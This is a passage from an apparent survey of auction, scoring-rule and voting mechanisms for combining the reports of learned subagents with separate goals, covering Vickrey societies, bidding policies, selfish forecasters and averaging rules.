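High bids cause a second problem when there are several steps, because the previous winner receives the highest bid while the new winner pays only the second-highest. Suppose an agent bids 100 for a state worth 1, and its only rival bids 0.5. The agent pays 0.5, but the previous winner receives 100. Agents at earlier steps then compete to reach a state that is worth little. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

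They address both problems by giving each agent a duplicate that performs the same action, and call the result a *cloned Vickrey society*. Duplicates have the same true value, so if both bid honestly, the highest and second-highest bids are equal. The winner then pays exactly what the previous winner receives, so no money is created. Their main theorem states that honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium of this society, in which the winner pays its own bid.

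The theorem doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium. If one of the first agent's copies bids 100 and everyone else bids 0, still no one gains by changing their bid. Duplicates help because Chang and colleagues train both copies as one shared network, so if one learns to bid about 100, the other does too. The winner then pays about 100 for something worth 1, and training pushes the bids down.

Their experiments support this explanation in small problems. The first was a single choice among four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They randomly left out some bidders in each round so that every agent sometimes had a chance to win. The society with duplicates learned bids closest to the true values and chose the best actions, compared with versions in which winners paid their own bids, paid second prices without duplicates, or paid nothing. Without duplicates, second-price bids were more spread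 out. An agent whose action is worth 0.8 and whose closest rival bids 0.6 pays 0.6 whether it bids 0.7 or 1, so it has no incentive to bid exactly 0.8.

The second experiment, Chain, tested for bubbles. The system starts at the left end of a row of six positions and can move left or right. It gets a reward of 0.8 for reaching the right end, and the episode stops after 20 steps if it hasn't got there. Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules.

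| Payment rule | Winner pays | Previous winner receives | Without duplicates | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Bids near zero | Value passed back along the chain |
| Plain Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Bubble | Bubble |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Bids near zero | Value passed back, bids closer to true values |

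In the bubbles, the agent for moving left outbid the one for moving right, although moving right is always better. Adding duplicate agents didn't prevent this under the plain Vickrey rule. The agents drew their bids at random from learned distributions, so even duplicates usually submitted different bids, and the previous winner still received more than the new winner paid. Preventing the bubbles required both duplicates and a payment rule that conserves money, and agents trained with both also learned fastest.

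Bids in these experiments were limited to between 0 and 1, which restricts how far a bubble can grow. Each result is an average over three or five runs. Unlike A and B, the agents ultimately get all their income from one shared reward, so the market identifies which actions contributed to it. To use the market for A and B, a designer would first have to merge their goals into a single reward, which is the problem the combination rule is meant to solve.

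### An auction among selfish policies

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, study subagents that do have separate goals. In their main example, a robot on a 30 × 30 grid has to feed cats that wander and disappear after a while. Each cat has its own policy, which earns reward only for feeding that cat. Every few steps, each policy proposes an action and bids between 0 and a maximum $\beta$. The highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction, with ties broken at random. When a cat appears or disappears, the designer adds or removes a copy of the policy without retraining the others.

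The charge is the bid multiplied by a rate $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Under *winner-pays*, only the policy that takes control pays it, and under *all-pay*, every policy pays for its own bid. Without a charge, all the policies overbid.

What a policy should bid depends on its *control gain* $G_i$, which is the reward it can expect if it controls the next interval minus the reward it can expect if the rival worst for it does. A policy whose cat sits next to all the others has a small control gain, because whoever wins will drive the robot its way. If policy $i$ bids $b_i$ and wins with probability $p_i$, its expected payoff above the losing value is

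$$p_i(G_i-\rho b_i)\ \text{ under winner-pays},\qquad p_iG_i-\rho b_i\ \text{ under all-pay}.$$

The winner-pays theorem covers a single auction with whole-number bids. Suppose the largest possible charge, $\rho\beta$, exceeds every policy's control gain, and the largest control gain exceeds the next by more than $\rho$. Then, by the theorem, the policy with the largest gain wins in every Nash equilibrium in which the policies don't randomize. If another policy were winning, the policy with the largest gain could outbid it by one, and its gain would still exceed the charge.

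The proof has a gap when bids tie. Take $\rho=0.5$, a maximum bid of 20, and gains of 9.8 and 9.2, which meet the conditions. If both policies bid 18, each pays 9 when it wins. The first nets 0.8 when it wins, which is half the time, so it expects 0.4. It would get only 0.3 by raising its bid to 19. The second would lose money by raising its bid. Neither gains by changing its bid, so they share control equally. Requiring the gains to differ by more than $2\rho$ rules out this case.

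The winner's bid also doesn't have to be honest, so the auction isn't strategyproof even though the theorem identifies who wins. For example, if two policies have gains of 10 and 6 and the same charge rate, one equilibrium has the first bidding 12 and the second bidding 11. The first is charged 6 for control worth 10 to it, so its bid reflects the rival's gain more than its own.

The all-pay theorem requires at least three policies and a strict order among the largest gain $G_1$, the second-largest $G_2$ and the rest. No equilibrium without randomization exists, but there is a unique one with it, in which the policy with the largest gain wins with probability

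$$1-\frac{G_2}{2G_1}.$$

When the favourite gains 10 from control and the runner-up gains 6, the favourite draws its bid uniformly from 0 to $6/\rho$. The runner-up bids zero 40% of the time and otherwise draws from the same range, and everyone else bids zero. The favourite therefore wins 70% of the time, which is the 40% when the runner-up bids zero plus half of the remaining 60%. Its expected gain from control is 7 and its average payment is 3, while the runner-up's expected gain and average payment are both 1.8.

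Shabadi and Mallik compared both auctions with a single policy trained on the total reward and with deep W-learning. Deep W-learning, an earlier method, also trains one policy per goal but selects among them by a learned measure of urgency. In the Atari games Assault and Air-raid, each enemy ship counted as a separate goal. The Cat Feeder score is the number of cats fed minus the number that disappeared unfed. All scores are averages over ten runs.

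| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | **3,903** |
| All-pay auction | **72.5** | **577** | 3,870 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| Single policy | −14.2 (best of three versions) | 359 | 3,549 |

The auctions did best everywhere, and the policies kept performing well with up to 14 cats after training with eight. But the scores don't show how much the bidding contributed. In Assault most winner-pays bids were zero, so the system usually chose the controlling policy at random and still beat the single policy. Splitting the task evidently helped by itself, perhaps because each policy could learn from rewards for its own target. In Air-raid the single policy's score had a standard deviation of 1,170 across runs, about three times the gap between its score and the auctions' scores.

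Cat Feeder is the better test because its policies used a wide range of bids, but its settings don't meet the conditions of the winner-pays theorem. The charge rate was 0.1 and the maximum bid was 6, so the largest possible charge was 0.6, while feeding a cat earned 50 and losing one brought a penalty of 50. When control decides whether a cat gets fed, a policy can bid the maximum for almost no charge, and if two policies both do this, their bids don't indicate which gains more. The theory also gives no reason to expect all-pay to beat winner-pays by 23 points, because the less urgent policy sometimes wins under all-pay.

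In the running example, this kind of auction can choose only Left or Right, like Simpkins and Isbell's arbitrator. A's control gain is 10 and B's is 9, so A wins if the charge rate is low. The unweighted total that Shabadi and Mallik aim to maximize is then 10, although Middle would give 13.

Shabadi and Mallik point out a related limitation. If one cat is about to disappear in one corner and the others are in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the single urgent cat even though feeding the majority would earn more. Suppose the lone policy gains 10 from control and each of three others would gain 6 if the robot went their way. The auction compares 10 with 6, because the three don't combine their bids. Under an externality charge with equal weights, the lone policy would owe 18 for a gain of 10, so the robot would go to the three. They plan to look for ways to account for such group urgency,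 such as adding a majority vote.

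## Rewarding accurate forecasts and penalising broken promises

An externality charge depends only on the subagents' reports, so the designer never finds out whether Left was really worth 10 to A. But sometimes later events show whether a report was right. If a subagent predicts that an action will earn a reward of 10 and it earns 4, the designer can give that subagent less influence next time.

Tying a subagent's influence to its track record works even when the designer doesn't know why a report was wrong. Noise, the illusion of control and strategic exaggeration can all produce wrong forecasts, and the subagent loses influence in each case. But the designer has to choose how to measure accuracy, and some natural measures reward exaggeration.

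### Influence as a payment

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who want influence. Before each yes-or-no event in a series, every expert reports a probability, and an algorithm combines the reports using a weight for each expert. After the event, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by $1-\eta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss (a measure of how wrong the report was) and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Each expert reports whatever maximizes its expected weight, whereas the standard theory assumes that experts report what they believe. The weight update therefore acts as a reward.

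Suppose an expert believes that an event has a probability of 0.7. Absolute loss is the distance between the probability the expert reports and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Squared loss is the square of that distance.

| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | **0.21** |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 | **0.30** | 0.30 |

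The expert does best by claiming to be certain under absolute loss, but by reporting its true belief under squared loss. If it believes $b$ and reports $p$, its expected squared loss is $b(1-b)+(p-b)^2$, so misreporting adds the square of the difference between its report and its belief.

Exaggerated forecasts can hide useful information from the algorithm. In an example by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, one expert believes an event has a probability of 0.49 and another is certain that it will happen. Under absolute loss, the first reports 0 and the second reports 1. With equal weights, the reports are tied, although the average belief is about 0.75.

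A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that honesty is optimal for experts who want weight if and only if the weight update is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, honesty remains optimal even if experts collude to maximize their combined weight, because each expert's weight depends only on its own report and the event. The externality charge does not protect against collusion.

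### What honesty costs

If the designer wants to minimize squared loss, the standard update already makes honesty optimal for experts, so the designer loses no performance by accommodating selfish ones. Problems arise when the designer cares about a loss that isn't proper. Absolute loss is a realistic example, since the polling site FiveThirtyEight used it as its main measure for rating pollsters.

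The usual benchmark is the loss of the single best expert in hindsight. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus that expert's, and regret "vanishes" if the average per event approaches zero. With honest experts and absolute loss, a deterministic algorithm can keep its loss to about twice the best expert's, and a randomized one can make its regret vanish. With selfish experts, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove the following limits for long series of events:

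- The standard deterministic algorithm, which encourages exaggeration, can lose at least four times as much as the best expert.
- A deterministic algorithm with a proper scoring rule loses at most $2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.41, times as much.
- A randomized algorithm with a proper scoring rule loses at most 2.62 times as much.
- Under mild conditions on how experts misreport, no randomized algorithm of this weight-updating kind has vanishing regret, whether or not it makes honesty optimal.

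The last result holds because a proper scoring rule has to reward caution, which absolute loss doesn't. Suppose one expert always reports 0.5, while another always reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time. Both have an average absolute loss of 0.5, but their average squared losses are 0.25 and 0.5. An update based on squared loss therefore gives the cautious expert more weight, even though the two are equal by the designer's own measure, absolute loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct sequences of events in which the algorithm follows the cautious expert at the wrong time.

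These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In simulations with ten experts and 200,000 events, the algorithm's loss fell to about 1.003 times the best expert's under proper scoring rules, but stayed at 1.14 times with the standard update and selfish reports.

### Competing for a share

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that experts care about their share of the total weight, not the weight itself. If every expert's weight doubles, nobody gains influence. Squared loss no longer guarantees honesty once experts compete for shares.

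In one example, ten experts start with equal weights, which are updated by the standard multiplicative weights rule with a learning rate of 0.5 and then divided by their total. One expert believes that an event has a probability of 0.5, and the other nine report 0. If this expert reports honestly, its expected share of the total weight after the update is 12.57%. If it reports 0.62, its expected share rises to 12.66%. When the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. It therefore gains by shifting its report towards the outcome in which its rivals would lose more weight.

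Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive with an algorithm called Weighted-Score Update, in which the experts effectively bet their shares against each other:

1. Each of the $K$ experts starts with a share of $1/K$.
2. The experts report, and the algorithm follows one of them, drawn with probability equal to its share.
3. Each expert stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its share. After the event, it gets back its stake multiplied by one minus its own loss plus the average loss, where the average weights each expert by its share.
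4. The expert's new share is this payout plus the part it didn't stake.

If $\pi_i$ is expert $i$'s share and $\ell_i$ is its loss, the new share is

$$\pi_i'=\pi_i\Big(1-\eta\Big[\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\Big]\Big)
=\pi_i\Big(1-\eta(1-\pi_i)\ell_i+\eta\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_j\ell_j\Big).$$

The first form shows that experts with below-average losses gain share. The shares still add up to 1 because the changes in share cancel. The second form shows why honesty is optimal. The expert can't affect the last sum, and its share falls linearly as its own loss rises, so it maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss. Honest reporting does this if the loss is proper. In the ten-expert example, reporting 0.62 instead of 0.5 now lowers the expected share from 11.13% to 11.06%.

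Staking only a fraction of its influence protects a good expert from a single bad forecast. If it staked everything and made one large error while the others were right, it could lose nearly all its influence and take a long time to recover.

The same formula gives a bound on regret. The best expert's share starts at $1/K$, changes by a factor of $1-\eta L_t$ at each event, where $L_t$ is its loss minus the average loss, and can never exceed 1. So the average loss can't stay far above the best expert's for long, since the best expert's share would then grow past 1. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ for $x\le 1/2$ gives a regret $R$ after $T$ events of at most

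$$R\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta T=2\sqrt{T\ln K}\quad\text{when}\quad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}}.$$

For ten experts and 10,000 events, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per event. It grows with $T$ and $K$ at the best possible rate for general losses, even with honest experts. Freeman and colleagues also ran the algorithm on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, and its regret was almost identical to that of multiplicative weights. The forecasters weren't competing for influence over either algorithm, so this shows that the new update is about as accurate on the same reports, but not that it makes people more honest.

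### Experts who look further ahead

The proof covers experts who care only about their share after the next event. Subagents trained on long-run influence would also care about their share after later events, and under Weighted-Score Update they can sometimes gain by misreporting. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two experts and two events. The first expert believes the events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and the second reports 0.4 and 0. For learning rates above about 0.15, the first expert slightly increases its expected final share by reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7 for the first event.

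This happens because, with two experts, an expert's share of the influence grows fastest when it is near one half. The first expert expects to do better on the second event, so it wants a share near one half going into it. Moving its first report towards its rival's makes that share less uncertain. The gain is only about a millionth of the total influence at a learning rate of 0.5, but Freeman and colleagues leave open whether it can be larger in other cases.

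One response is to accept small misreports. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) begins with contests in which the forecaster with the best total score wins. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the most accurate, but she can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time. In practice, the winner of a 2017 basketball-forecasting contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, admitted to distorting their predictions.

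Frongillo and colleagues use Follow the Regularized Leader, an established learning algorithm, to make each forecaster's chance of selection change gradually with its score, so one small change in a report can no longer decide who wins. They prove that any report too far from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the other forecasters do. Over $T$ rounds, regret relative to the forecasters' true beliefs grows only with $\sqrt T$, even if they care about all future rounds. According to the summary in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), the permitted distance between report and belief shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

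*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first algorithm that makes honesty strictly optimal for far-sighted experts and also has vanishing regret. Before each new event, the algorithm redraws a lottery for every past event. Each lottery picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss on the past event. The algorithm then follows the expert with the fewest penalty points. An honest report minimizes an expert's chance of a penalty point, and fewer points always improve its chance of selection, however far ahead the expert looks.

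The lotteries waste information, because each one uses only a single expert's loss. With $N$ experts, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for Weighted-Score Update. For 1,000 experts, $\sqrt N$ is about 32 and $\sqrt{\ln N}$ is about 2.6. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that some extra regret is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

Their proof also requires every expert to believe that rounds are independent of each other, both in their events and in the other experts' reports. This belief may be reasonable for unrelated football games, but not for a robot whose next situation depends on its last move.

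### From forecasts to promised rewards

The experts discussed so far all predicted the same outside event, and everyone could see the outcome. A subagent that recommends an action instead promises that taking it will bring a certain reward. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) bases a theory of decision-making on testing such promises.

The theory is meant for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know. For example, an agent may have to choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. An agent that faces many choices of this kind can instead learn which recommendations to trust.

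In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, an agent makes a series of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a procedure that recommends an option and promises a reward. At each step, the agent makes an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, then receives the actual reward $r_t$. They call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

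The agent must not overestimate in the long run. That is, the average

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(e_t-r_t)$$

must have no positive limit: for any margin above zero, it must eventually stay below that margin.

The agent must also have good grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. It rejects hypothesis $h$ whenever the promised reward $h_t$ is higher than its own estimate $e_t$. If it does this infinitely often, it must also test $h$ by following its recommendations in some set of rounds $M$, and the record

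$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects $h$. In other words, the hypothesis must keep promising more than it delivers.

Together, these conditions constrain what the agent earns. Suppose every decision includes a safe option worth 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 0.6 always keeps its promise, so its record can never fall. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so the agent's own estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. Either condition alone would be too weak, because an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or outbid every hypothesis by always estimating 1.

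### The decision auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an auction can implement these conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts its bid as the estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A Vickrey auction would also work, but they chose the simpler rule. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that none stays bankrupt forever. In their example, hypothesis $i$ gets $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$.

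In the running example, let the agent's reward be the weighted total of A's and B's true values, divided by ten. The reward is then 0.55 for Left, 0.645 for Middle and 0.405 for Right. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends Left and promises 0.9, while hypothesis 2 recommends Middle and promises 0.645. Both start with no wealth, and the first tie goes to hypothesis 1.

| Round | Wealth of hypothesis 1 | Its bid for Left | Hypothesis 2's bid for Middle | Action |
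|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.9 | 0.25 | Left |
| 8 | 1.04 | 0.9 | 0.645 | Left |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.645 | Left |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.645 | Left |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.645 | **Middle** |
| 13 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.645 | Left |

Hypothesis 1 wins the first 11 rounds because it promises more and because hypothesis 2 needs several allowances before it can bid in full. But hypothesis 1 loses 0.35 each time it wins, since it pays 0.9 and receives a reward of 0.55. In round 12, its wealth is too low to outbid hypothesis 2, which is accurate, so the agent takes Middle. The next allowance lets hypothesis 1 win again, but the allowances keep shrinking, so it takes longer to save up for each new test. The agent takes Left in 23 of the first 50 rounds and 7 of the next 50, and the share of all rounds in which it takes Left tends to zero.

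The allowances also limit how much the agent can overestimate its rewards, because hypotheses can only lose money they have received. With the allowances in the example, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average over the first 1,000 rounds, even with infinitely many hypotheses.

The theory guarantees little about speed, however, because it describes long-run behaviour. The agent must keep testing bad advice forever, which could be unacceptable if a single test does serious damage. It also aims only for the best reward on the current decision and ignores effects on later ones. Finally, the agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

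### What outcomes can't settle

In real decisions, the system usually sees only the result of the action it takes. Penalising broken promises therefore stops A from overstating its favourite but not from understating the compromise. If A reports 10, 0, 0, Left wins every time, so the system never tries Middle and can't discover that A's value for it is false. The same problem arises with the accidental errors in A's estimates.

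Occasional random actions would again expose the error. Freeman and colleagues use a similar method when the learner sees only the forecast of the expert it follows. They give every expert some chance of being selected and divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which makes the estimated loss correct on average. But this exploration adds to the learner's loss, and their bound on regret grows with $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

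Even if every report can be checked, A may accept a penalty to get a decision it prefers. The forecasting models assume that experts want only influence, whereas A wants Left to win. Suppose the designer subtracts $\lambda$ times the squared error in A's report from A's reward. If B is honest, A can make Left win by reporting Middle as 4.2 instead of 6. A gains 4 and loses $1.8^2\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above about 1.23 deters it. But if B valued Middle at 5 instead of 7, the honest totals would be 5.55 for Middle and 5.5 for Left, and A could make Left win by reporting Middle as 5.9. A would still gain 4 but lose only $0.01\lambda$, so $\lambda$ would have to be over 400 to deter it.

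No fixed penalty rate for inaccuracy works in every case, because a tiny misreport can change the winner when the totals are nearly equal. An externality charge handles this case correctly because it depends on the report's effect on B, not on the size of the error. Forcing Left would gain A only 2.2 in weighted units, but A would be charged for B's loss of 2.25, so A would lose overall.

A more basic difficulty is that A and B may have no factual disagreement at all. A says that Left is worth 10 by its goal, B says that Left is worth 0 by its own, and both are right. Taking Left a thousand times would confirm both reports without showing which goal should count for more. The decision auction chose Middle only because the reward already combined the two goals with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the reward had been A's alone, the same auction would have learned to choose Left. (A designer could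 use markets for beliefs, auctions for plans and votes for goals, but the votes would again give subagents a reason to exaggerate.)

The theory of bounded inductive rationality even predicts exaggeration if A itself is such an agent. Suppose A chooses a report made up of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and its reward is how much it values the resulting action. Reporting 10, 0, 0 guarantees Left whatever B does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option always guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can readily identify that option, the agent will learn to earn at least that much on average. So A will learn to get Left almost every time, even if that means misreporting Middle's value.

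## Capping the total and letting subagents compete

If training rewards A for what the system does, A will tend to learn whichever report increases its reward under the rule. A designer can accept this and judge the rule by the decision it produces in equilibrium, rather than by whether the reports are honest. This works only if an equilibrium exists, training reaches it, and the resulting decision is good.

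This approach requires less than the others because the designer doesn't have to read the subagents' true values, charge for influence or check forecasts against outcomes. But the designer must limit what each subagent can submit, or A and B will outbid each other forever. A limit alone isn't enough, since A can still force Left under a weighted sum of capped reports. Some other aggregation rules do better with the same limit.

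### Averaging a quantity

Suppose three subagents of equal weight control a dial that runs from 0 to 10, and the system sets it to the mean of their reports. Their favourite settings are 2, 3 and 10, and each likes a setting less the further it lies from its favourite. Honest reports give 5. The subagent that favours 2 can lower this to 4.33 by reporting 0. The one that favours 3 can then lower it to 3.33 by also reporting 0. Both would still like a lower setting but can't report less than 0, and the subagent that favours 10 is already reporting the maximum. So the reports stay at 0, 0 and 10, and the dial at 3.33.

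Renault and Trannoy (2003) proved in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that a contest of this kind always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same outcome. In equilibrium, a subagent whose favourite is above the outcome must report the maximum, 10, since otherwise it would gain by reporting slightly more. A subagent whose favourite is below the outcome must report 0 for the same reason in reverse. Suppose one equilibrium gave a mean of 3 and another gave 4. Subagents with favourites of 4 or more would report 10 in the first equilibrium, and all the others would report 0 in the second. Every subagent would then report at least as much in the first equilibrium as in the second, which is impossible because the first has the lower mean.

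They also give a formula for the outcome. For $n$ subagents with equal weights and favourites $b_1,\dots,b_n$, it is

$$\operatorname{median}\Big(b_1,\dots,b_n,\ \tfrac{10}{n},\ \tfrac{20}{n},\dots,\tfrac{10(n-1)}{n}\Big).$$

The fixed points are the means that result when one subagent reports 10 and the rest report 0, when two report 10, and so on. In the example they are 3.33 and 6.67, and the median of 2, 3, 3.33, 6.67 and 10 is 3.33. Adding the ends of the scale, 0 and 10, doesn't change the median. Taking the median of the reports and the fixed points is one of Moulin's strategyproof rules. Exaggerated reports to an averaging rule therefore lead to the same setting as honest reports to this median rule.

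With unequal weights, the fixed points depend on the weights, and if there are only two subagents, the single fixed point is ten times the weight of the one with the higher favourite. Suppose Left, Middle and Right were the settings 0, 5 and 10, and the system rounded the weighted mean to the nearest of them. A would report 0 and B would report 10, giving a mean of 4.5, so Middle would win. It would win in every equilibrium, because A can keep the mean at or below 4.5 by reporting 0, and B can keep it at or above 4.5 by reporting 10. But the rule would also choose Middle if Middle were worth only 1 to each of them.

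Renault and Trannoy were interested in averaging because it gives minorities some influence. If 60% of a group want 0 and 40% want 10, the median is 0 but averaging gives 4. They note that some taxes already work like this. French companies must pay a training tax but can choose which institution receives it, so the division of the money is an average of their choices, weighted by what each pays.

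They also consider a tighter cap on reports, which can stop a minority from pulling the outcome too far. If reports in the three-subagent example are capped at 6, the fixed points fall to 2 and 4, and the outcome to 3. The equilibrium reports are 0, 3 and 6, so the subagent that favours 3 gets its preferred outcome by reporting honestly.

The equilibrium can differ considerably from the honest mean. In a later paper, Renault and Trannoy found that when the favourites of a large group average 5, the outcome lies between roughly 3 and 7. In an extreme case, about 71% of the group favour a setting just above 7.1 and the rest favour 0. The honest mean is about 5, but the majority all report 10, so the outcome is about 7.1.

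*An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura, 2008) extends the result to every rule that treats participants alike, can produce any setting, responds smoothly to each report, and always moves up when a report goes up. Strategic play under any such rule leads to a median of the participants' favourite settings and some fixed points, so switching to another of these rules won't recover the honest mean.

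The designer could also use that median directly and get honest reports. However, Yamamura points out that a median rule also has bad equilibria. If three subagents all favour 2 but all report 9, the median is 9, and no single subagent can change it. Under averaging, each could lower the result by reporting less, so they wouldn't all keep reporting 9. Yamamura also shows that groups can't gain by jointly departing from the averaging equilibrium.

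*Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) reports that participants who keep switching to their best replies reach an equilibrium from any starting point. Learned subagents should find averaging easier than a median for a related reason. Every small change in a report moves the mean and so changes the subagent's reward, whereas most small changes do not move a median.

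### When scores become approvals

Many decisions are between actions that have no natural order. Under score voting, each participant gives every option a score within a fixed range, and the option with the highest total wins. This is the capped contest between A and B with more voters and equal weights. Strategic behaviour is easier to predict when there are many voters.

Myerson and Weber's 1993 model of large elections explains why. A voter's scores matter only if they break a tie, and the model assumes that the chance of breaking a tie between options $i$ and $j$ is proportional to the difference between the scores $b_i$ and $b_j$ that the voter gives them. If $p_{ij}$ measures how likely that tie is and $u_i$ is what option $i$ is worth to the voter, the expected gain from voting is

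$$\sum_{i<j}p_{ij}\,(b_i-b_j)(u_i-u_j).$$

This sum multiplies the score $b_i$ by $\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}(u_i-u_j)$, which doesn't depend on the voter's scores. The voter should give option $i$ the maximum score if this multiplier is positive and the minimum if it is negative. An intermediate score is never better than both extremes.

In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier call a ballot extremal if it doesn't treat all options alike and isn't a mixture of other permitted ballots. They prove that two rules that add up scores have equivalent equilibria in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same apart from scale. Score voting is therefore equivalent to *approval voting*, in which a voter either approves or doesn't approve each option, so offering voters a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 doesn't change who can win.

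If the limit instead applies to the total points a voter can hand out, strategic voters put all their points on one option. This makes the rule equivalent to *plurality voting*, where each voter names a single option.

The choice between these limits affects whether voters support a compromise. Suppose a voter in a large election has B's values of 0, 7 and 9 for Left ($L$), Middle ($M$) and Right ($R$). If each option has its own limit, the voter gives Middle full marks whenever $7p_{LM}>2p_{MR}$, that is, whenever a tie between Left and Middle is more than 2/7 as likely as one between Middle and Right. If the limit is on the total, a point given to Middle can't go to Right. The voter then backs Middle only if $7p_{LM}>9p_{LR}+4p_{MR}$, which is much harder to satisfy. So a cap on total influence discourages votes for a second choice, even though it looks like the fairest way to restrain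 subagents.

These results don't hold in small electorates, where one voter can noticeably change which options are in contention. *Preference Intensity Representation* includes an example with seven voters and scores of 0, 1 or 2. One voter picks at random among three ballots, which makes the totals uncertain for everyone else. For two of the others, the only best reply gives their second choice a 1. A 2 would make it beat their favourite outright, and a 0 would let their least favourite option win too often. Most modular systems have few subagents, so a designer can't assume that their scores will all be extreme. Even so, according to the earlier working paper *Overstating*, finer scores don't significantly change which options can win in small electorates.

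### Linking many decisions

If each decision has its own cap, every subagent will claim the highest stakes allowed every time, whereas a cap on the total across many decisions limits how often it can do so. Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed a rule based on this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005 manuscript, published 2007). Each participant reports its values for a large batch of similar decisions, and it must report each value as often as it is expected to hold that value. The system then treats the reports as true and picks the best action for each decision.

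For example, suppose A and B face 100 decisions among Left, Middle and Right. B always values them at 0, 7 and 9. A is equally likely to value them at 10, 6 and 0, a mild objection to Middle, or at 10, 1 and 0, a strong one. The designer requires A to report each set of values exactly 50 times.

| A's true values | A's report | Winner | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 | 10, 6, 0 | Middle | 6 |
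| 10, 6, 0 | 10, 1, 0 | Left | 10 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 10, 1, 0 | Left | 10 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 10, 6, 0 | Middle | 1 |

The quota discourages false claims without the designer having to find out which objections are real. Without it, A would always claim a strong objection and get 10 every time. With it, each false claim gains A 4 but uses up a claim that A needs for another decision, where it loses 9. If A has each set of values 50 times, honest reports give it an average of 8, and swapping all the reports would give it 5.5.

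Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a vote between two options. Each of two participants is equally likely to prefer either option, and getting its way is worth either 1 or 2. In a single vote, both would claim 2, so the designer's best option is to hold a simple vote and toss a coin if they disagree. The participants' combined value then averages 2.25. If the designer knew the stakes, the average could rise to about 2.38. If the participants face many such votes and each can claim high stakes in only half of them, both do best by saving those claims for the votes they care about most.

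Their theorem covers any number of participants, with some adjustments to the rule. It assumes that there are finitely many options and possible sets of values, that values are independent across both participants and decisions, that each participant's total value is the sum over decisions, and that nobody's values depend on what another participant knows. The designer's target must also be efficient in the sense that no other rule would give someone more on average without giving someone else less. The following then holds as the number of linked decisions grows:

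- There is an equilibrium in which participants lie only as often as the quotas force them to, and the chance of a wrong choice on any decision tends to zero.
- A participant that is as honest as possible gets close to its target average, whatever the others do.
- Every equilibrium gives each participant close to its target average.
- The most that any group can gain by coordinating its reports tends to zero.

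The rule needs no payments. It also doesn't need a common unit, because the quotas limit how often a participant can make a claim, whatever unit the claim is in.

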